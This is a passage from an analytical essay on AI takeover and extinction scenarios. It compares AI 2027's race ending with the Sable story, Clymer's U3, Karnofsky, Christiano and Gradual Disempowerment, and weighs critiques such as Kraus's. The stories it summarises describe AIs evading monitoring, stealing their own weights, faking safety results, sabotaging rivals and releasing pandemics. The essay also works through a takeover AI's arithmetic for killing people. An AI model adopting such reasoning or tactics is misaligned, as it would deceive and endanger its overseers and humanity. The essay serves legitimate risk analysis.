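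None of this applies to the race ending, where the AIs have been in control for about two and a half years before they kill anyone. Without the deaths from takeover, Greenblatt's original figures give an extinction risk of about 19%, far below the 80% used earlier as an illustrative probability for each premise. If the probability of takeover is 33%, as in that illustration, a 19% chance of extinction afterwards would bring the overall probability of extinction down to about 6%.

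But the 19% is an average over many possible AIs, some much kinder than Agent-4. The figure should be higher for an AI built to accumulate power and remove threats. How much higher depends on how much of the helpful chatbot remains in Agent-4, and the story only hints at that.

### What killing gains Consensus-1

Kokotajlo has said little about why the AI kills people instead of keeping some. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked him what happens once the AIs no longer need humans for their plans. "And then they kill all the people, all the humans," he replied. Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it a little harder to grow carrots in the backyard, and Kokotajlo agreed.

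The comparison to a gardener who kills bunnies fits an indifferent AI, but a gardener could also put up a fence. Whether he does depends on the price of the fence and whether he minds killing bunnies. Soares and his critics similarly disagree about how many resources an AI would need to keep people alive and whether it would mind killing them.

Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours that the authors chose the most plausible continuation at each point, but this doesn't mean they considered the other outcomes unlikely. The most plausible of five possibilities can have a probability only just above 20%.

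By July 2026 he thought AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, as he said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An AI could do that and still keep some people alive. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also leaves open whether it would. According to one of its authors, the short alternative scenarios published with it end ambiguously.

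Consensus-1 could gain land, time and safety by killing people. In the story it kills them for land, but that is a weak reason. At 100 square metres each, all 8.2 billion people would fit into 820,000 square kilometres, about half a percent of the Earth's land. Feeding them would take more room or more energy, but the AI will soon have the resources of the solar system.

Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why a small motive to keep people alive might not be enough. But Consensus-1 has already waited unusually long to be sure of winning, so it would be strange if it refused to wait one more month. If it had no concern for people at all, though, it would still have no reason to wait.

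The remaining possible reason to kill people is safety. Greenblatt commented that killing people at the end of *AI 2027* made almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over, and that killing them earlier would only have added risk. He is right about the takeover, but an AI that expects to own billions of galaxies has reason to worry about very small risks. If a month's delay loses the AI 83 trillionths of everything, a one-in-12-billion chance of losing everything is just as bad. Humans might well pose a danger of that size if they were free to build computers for the next million years.

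The same arithmetic applies to the attack. If the attack had more than one chance in 12 billion of making Consensus-1 lose everything, saving a month would not be worth the risk. By 2030 that chance may be close to zero, since the drones can deal with anything that goes wrong. So removing a threat is a better reason to kill than the one in the story, at least for an AI that doesn't care about people. An AI that cared a little could confine people without computers instead, giving up a little to do so.

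The likely motives Christiano lists in his reply to Soares only partly fit the race ending. He thinks humanity is most likely to die because powerful AIs are fighting one another and need to move fast. He also worries about weaker AIs that have to kill to win. Neither applies to Consensus-1, which has no rival and isn't weak. Finally, he suggests that an AI might want something particular that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

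A desire for a particular kind of Earth fits the story best. By 2035 the planet's surface has become what *AI 2027* calls "Agent-4's version of utopia", full of data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. If Consensus-1 wants these on Earth specifically, the rest of the solar system is no substitute, and people are in the way. This motive would make the story consistent, but it assumes something quite specific about the AI's goals, and *AI 2027* does not claim confidence in any specific guess about them.

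### The scans and the creatures

If 46 million robots did nothing but scan human brains, and each scan took an hour, they would need about a week to scan all 8.2 billion people. Greenblatt thinks the delay from collecting and scanning people would be comparable to the delay from moving them into shelters. So if Consensus-1 both scans and kills everyone, it accepts much of the delay that sparing them would have caused.

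Killing people but keeping their brain scans could make sense for an AI that values only information about them. A stored scan can't build a rival superintelligence, needs no food, and preserves most of what the AI might want to study. The memory bank in *AI 2027* also holds the genomes of all animals and plants, with brain scans where appropriate, so humans seem to get much the same treatment as other species. That looks more like curiosity than kindness, which fits Agent-4's strong drive to learn.

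The AI could also use the scans for trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. In the story, there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for another fifty million light years, so even if both sides set out at once and travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 25 million years. Data would be much easier to keep for that long than a human population. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that stored copies would also appeal to more kinds of buyer, because the AI could later rebuild the originals for anyone who wanted them.

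Greenblatt objects that beings who cared enough to pay would probably care about what people wanted, and most people want to stay alive. He thinks the AIs in the race ending could have worked this out before they killed anyone. If he is right, killing everyone was a mistake by Consensus-1's own standards, and a superintelligence should make few mistakes of that kind. But if the buyers are collectors who don't care what people wanted, or if there are no buyers, Consensus-1 lost nothing by killing everyone.

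The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the goals such AIs learn in training are probably related to success, science, cooperation with their own copies, and "appearing to be good". An AI that learned to seek approval from its human overseers might still want approval after it no longer needed them, and humans are a poor source of approval because they complain.

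Agent-4 therefore picked up something about humans in training other than concern for their survival. The reader who disagreed with Redwood Research's Greenblatt expected this. He thought that if an AI that took over still had some goal related to humans, the result would usually be crude imitations of people who constantly praised the AI. Another commenter asked whether an AI that wanted humans around might be satisfied with a simple fake, as a child who wants a pet can be with a plush toy. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to keep such specific desires after reflecting on its own goals, which is one reason he gives this cause of extinction only a 4% chance.

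Saving resources can't explain why Consensus-1 keeps human-like creatures and not people, because the creatures also need food, air and offices, and a few thousand humans would need little more. A weak motive would save people only if it were a motive to keep these particular people alive, and not just to have something human-like around.

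## How other takeover stories reach the same end

The race ending is one of several detailed stories about AIs taking over, and comparing them is a practical way to apply the substitution test. If the stories carry out a step in different ways, any one of those ways is replaceable. If every story needs the step, it may be required, though perhaps no author thought of a way around it. The comparison works better for takeover than for extinction, because four of the five other stories below either leave some people alive or don't settle whether anyone survives.

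### Stories with an attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose plot is outlined in SuperSummary's study guide of the same title. A company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on mathematical problems. Sable's reasoning changes so much that Galvanic can no longer monitor it reliably, and it plants thoughts that later training strengthens. Businesses buy access, and their copies of Sable secretly cooperate to steal the model and run it unmonitored on 2,000 chips. Sable raises money through fraud and freelance work and sabotages rival AI projects. It can't reach some military projects, so it causes a pandemic to weaken human control. Only AI can design treatments for the sick quickly enough, so people give it every available chip, and they build robots to replace dead workers. Within six months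 a tenth of humanity has died. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands itself well enough to become superintelligent. It builds molecular machines that copy themselves, and the remaining people die, either because Sable kills them or because its power plants boil the oceans.

Sable cripples humanity first, which reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 is superintelligent before it has any factories. The disease also has a different purpose, which is to make people dependent on Sable, because it still needs them to maintain its data centres.

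In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose a slow, comprehensible route. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. By their account, then, the fraud, the pandemic and the robots are all replaceable. But without the robots that people build, the faster story depends entirely on Sable inventing molecular machines, which takes it about a week, so readers who doubt that this is possible need the slow version.

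AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and also replaced some of the technology. It lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, much as current models do. AI in Context chose this design to show that the danger may not require a breakthrough. But staff can read ordinary text, so the video has more need to explain why nobody catches Sable.

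Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) as his worst nightmare, not a prediction. In the story, an AI called U3 takes over its maker's computers and fakes the results of safety experiments. It lets foreign spies steal it, so it soon runs in several countries. U3 can't wait for governments to give it armies, because rival AIs are catching up. It plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing, then starts a war by sending an American ship a fake order to fire. Once both countries have used up most of their long-range missiles, it releases engineered diseases. The workers in its hidden bases are criminals and cult members it has protected. About 3% of humanity, nearly 250 million people, survives. By 2031, robots outnumber human workers and U3 could kill everyone, but it has "a grain of morality" left and keeps the survivors in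 glass domes.

U3 attacks years before its machines can replace human workers, but it needs only enough workers to run its own bases, a possibility that worried Ajeya Cotra. One of Clymer's readers objected that 3% of humanity couldn't keep industry running, so the AI would soon stop working. That would be true if U3 needed the whole of today's economy. The plan is still much riskier than the one in *AI 2027*, because the surviving armed forces bomb the bases they can find.

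Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined through their numbers, even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person. If training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. They would then need a base that nobody could shut down. Human allies might rent one for them, or the AIs might fake a company's records and use its data centre. From there they could build weapons or break into other people's computers.

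Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will cooperate. He defines defeat as people ending up dead, enslaved or confined. His argument therefore supports the claim that AIs could win, but adds little to the case for extinction. When a reader asked why AIs with different goals would work together, Karnofsky replied that the chance was at least reasonably high if developers built them all by similar methods.

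### Stories without a shared plan

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that things will probably not go wrong through a sudden betrayal by one powerful AI. In the first part of his story, AIs become extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. Police forces bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People fix these problems for a while, but the fixes eventually become too complicated to make without AI, and countries that slow down fall behind.

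In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. Like Agent-5, they behave well because doing so earns them more influence, but they needn't have agreed on anything with each other. Then a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures too large for people to recover from. At that point, each AI gains more by seizing what it can than by continuing to cooperate with humans.

Christiano said little about how this would end, and the researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that readers were getting the wrong idea. The news site Vox, for example, had described the story as if it involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half, and expected a robot takeover within about a year of things going badly wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because the last chance to stop robots from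 killing people comes long before they start.

Christiano's story also has a point of no return, but it doesn't depend on capturing particular officials. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". This would be hard to reverse because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that doesn't require any AI to be hostile. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and countries that keep relying on people lose to those that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Each AI might do what its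 user asks while people as a whole lose control. Noticing the problem might not help, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them.

People could lose access to necessities in this way even if their income didn't fall. Suppose the economy doubles every year while people's share of its income halves, so their total income stays the same. If land prices rise in step with the economy, the amount of land they can afford halves each year, falling to about a thousandth of the original amount after ten years. People who already own farms wouldn't need to buy land, so for everyone to die, these owners would also have to lose their land, perhaps because governments stopped protecting their property.

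Kulveit and colleagues say that this process "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They cite a more definite forecast by Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through gradually ceding control at 50%, on top of other risks from AI, and thought that the last people would most likely die in the 2040s. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive, and no single AI or event is responsible.

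*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a serious weakness in the extinction version, because hungry people who could still vote, or block roads and cut cables, might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and armies to make protest much less effective, but the process could stop if people go hungry before governments have automated their security forces.

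### The routes compared

| Story | Trust from officials | Physical base | Rival AIs | Means of killing | Does everyone die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Central to the plot | Factories that governments approve | The main rival makes a deal | Biological weapons, then drones | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not needed; businesses and patients rely on Sable | Robots that replace dead workers, then molecular machines | Sable sabotages most of them | A pandemic, then deliberate killing or heat | Yes |
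| Clymer | U3 doesn't wait for it | Hidden bases with human workers, later robots | Some warn people, who ignore them | War and engineered diseases | No, about 3% survive |
| Karnofsky | Useful but not needed | A base safe from shutdown | He assumes they cooperate | Left open | Left open |
| Christiano | Institutions gradually come to rely on AI | Automated industry and armies | Many, with no common plan | Social breakdown, then robot armies | Left open |
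| Kulveit and colleagues | Governments adopt AI to compete | The ordinary economy | Many, none necessarily hostile | People lose access to necessities | Plausibly |

Only the first two stories clearly end in extinction. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book in Asterisk, reports a similar division among AI safety advocates. They widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether humanity would die out. Clymer's ending shows why extinction is disputed. By 2031, U3 is about as free to kill the survivors as Consensus-1 is in 2030, but the outcomes differ because U3 cares about people a little.

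A takeover seems possible without the trust of officials, since Sable and U3 steal what Agent-5 is given. But someone still has to run the AI on powerful computers and fail to notice what it's doing, so these stories rely on a company's misplaced trust instead of the government's. In Clymer's story, honest AIs also warn that U3 is misaligned, but officials dismiss the warnings because the companies that made those AIs would benefit if U3's maker slowed down. An AI that sides with humanity is therefore not much use unless people believe it or it is strong enough to act alone.

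AIs eventually get a physical economy in all six stories, although who builds it and when varies. No AI of comparable strength succeeds in protecting people in any of them. These two conditions look more like requirements than anything else in the table. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of competing AIs, an AI of comparable strength does protect people, and humanity survives.

A replaceable step can still affect the probability of takeover. Christiano said of his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that "you could cut out actually almost every single thing I say" and some risk would remain, but he added that each factor makes things a little worse. An AI that governments don't trust has to steal computers and hide its factories, and each theft could expose it. If governments had refused to trust Agent-5, a takeover would still have been possible, but Agent-5 would have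 needed a plan that was riskier for it.

The route in *Gradual Disempowerment* differs so much that it hardly supports the race ending. It doesn't need a misaligned superintelligence, the first of the seven premises. If that route is plausible, it makes extinction by AI more likely overall, but it doesn't make any step of *AI 2027* more likely.

The stories also differ on how much human choices matter. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier points out that humanity fails in *AI 2027* for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons", not because success was impossible. The close vote on Agent-4 is one example. Yudkowsky and Soares think different choices would mostly change how extinction happens, unless people stopped building such systems altogether.

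### Authors who read one another

Agreement among these authors is weak evidence, because they did not work independently. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's post and an essay by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. They and Karnofsky both thank Shulman, and Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano for a fuller version of one of his scenarios. Kokotajlo took part in the discussion under Christiano's post.

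The writers are also self-selected, since people who think an AI would probably fail to gain a physical base have little reason to write a story in which it succeeds. Every takeover story includes a successful takeover by definition, so we can't use these stories to estimate how often an AI would succeed.

The differences between the stories are more informative than their similarities. Clymer had talked to two of the people behind *AI 2027* and still wrote a story in which the AI doesn't wait for governments to arm it. If people with similar assumptions handle a step in different ways, that step is probably replaceable. If they all include the same step, it might be required, or they might have learned to think about the problem in the same way.

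### Three unsettled questions

Jakub Kraus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), he argues they fail to settle how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built it.

On the first question, Kraus doubts the book's comparison between training an AI and natural selection, because evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He also finds it hard to rule out that near-future AIs could contribute useful safety research without being dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on one that can. Kraus answers that they are assuming a sharp break between the weaker AIs and the stronger ones, which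 may never come.

His second objection is that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a chance to stop it. Galvanic could protect its model better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AIs could read everything a stronger one wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Sable has many other options, but Sable can't try them all freely. If Galvanic caught it stealing the model, it might not get a second attempt, so a long list of possible methods makes success look more likely than it is.

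Kraus also expects a superintelligence to face billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they think this is realistic. The narrow gaps between leading developers in late 2026 are evidence against their view, unless AI research speeds up enough to make a lead of weeks decisive.

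The Sable story is weakest on the third question. Nobody in it suspects that an AI caused the plague, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus thinks these assumptions are already unrealistic and would be much more so by the time an AI as capable as Sable existed. Events since his review give him some support. OpenAI traced the Australian intrusion to its own agent, and several AI executives endorsed a slowdown.

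The objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, in which humanity loses despite a whistleblower, public alarm and a formal vote. It is weaker still against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people may see exactly what is happening. That account also doesn't depend on the answer to the first question, because people could lose control even to AIs that follow instructions. Its weak point is the assumption that people would put up with the process for long enough.

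Kraus thinks it is far too early for sceptics of the danger to claim they were right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

The AI company Mechanize makes a harsher complaint in an essay quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. It says critics have "no standard argument to respond to", and that the book relies on parables and a fictional story instead of evidence. Critics can still challenge what the plots have in common, though it is frustrating to refute one plot and be told that another would do. Good evidence that robots won't be able to run a chip factory for the next 50 years would undermine nearly all of the six stories, whereas proof that Sable couldn't steal its own model would undermine only one.
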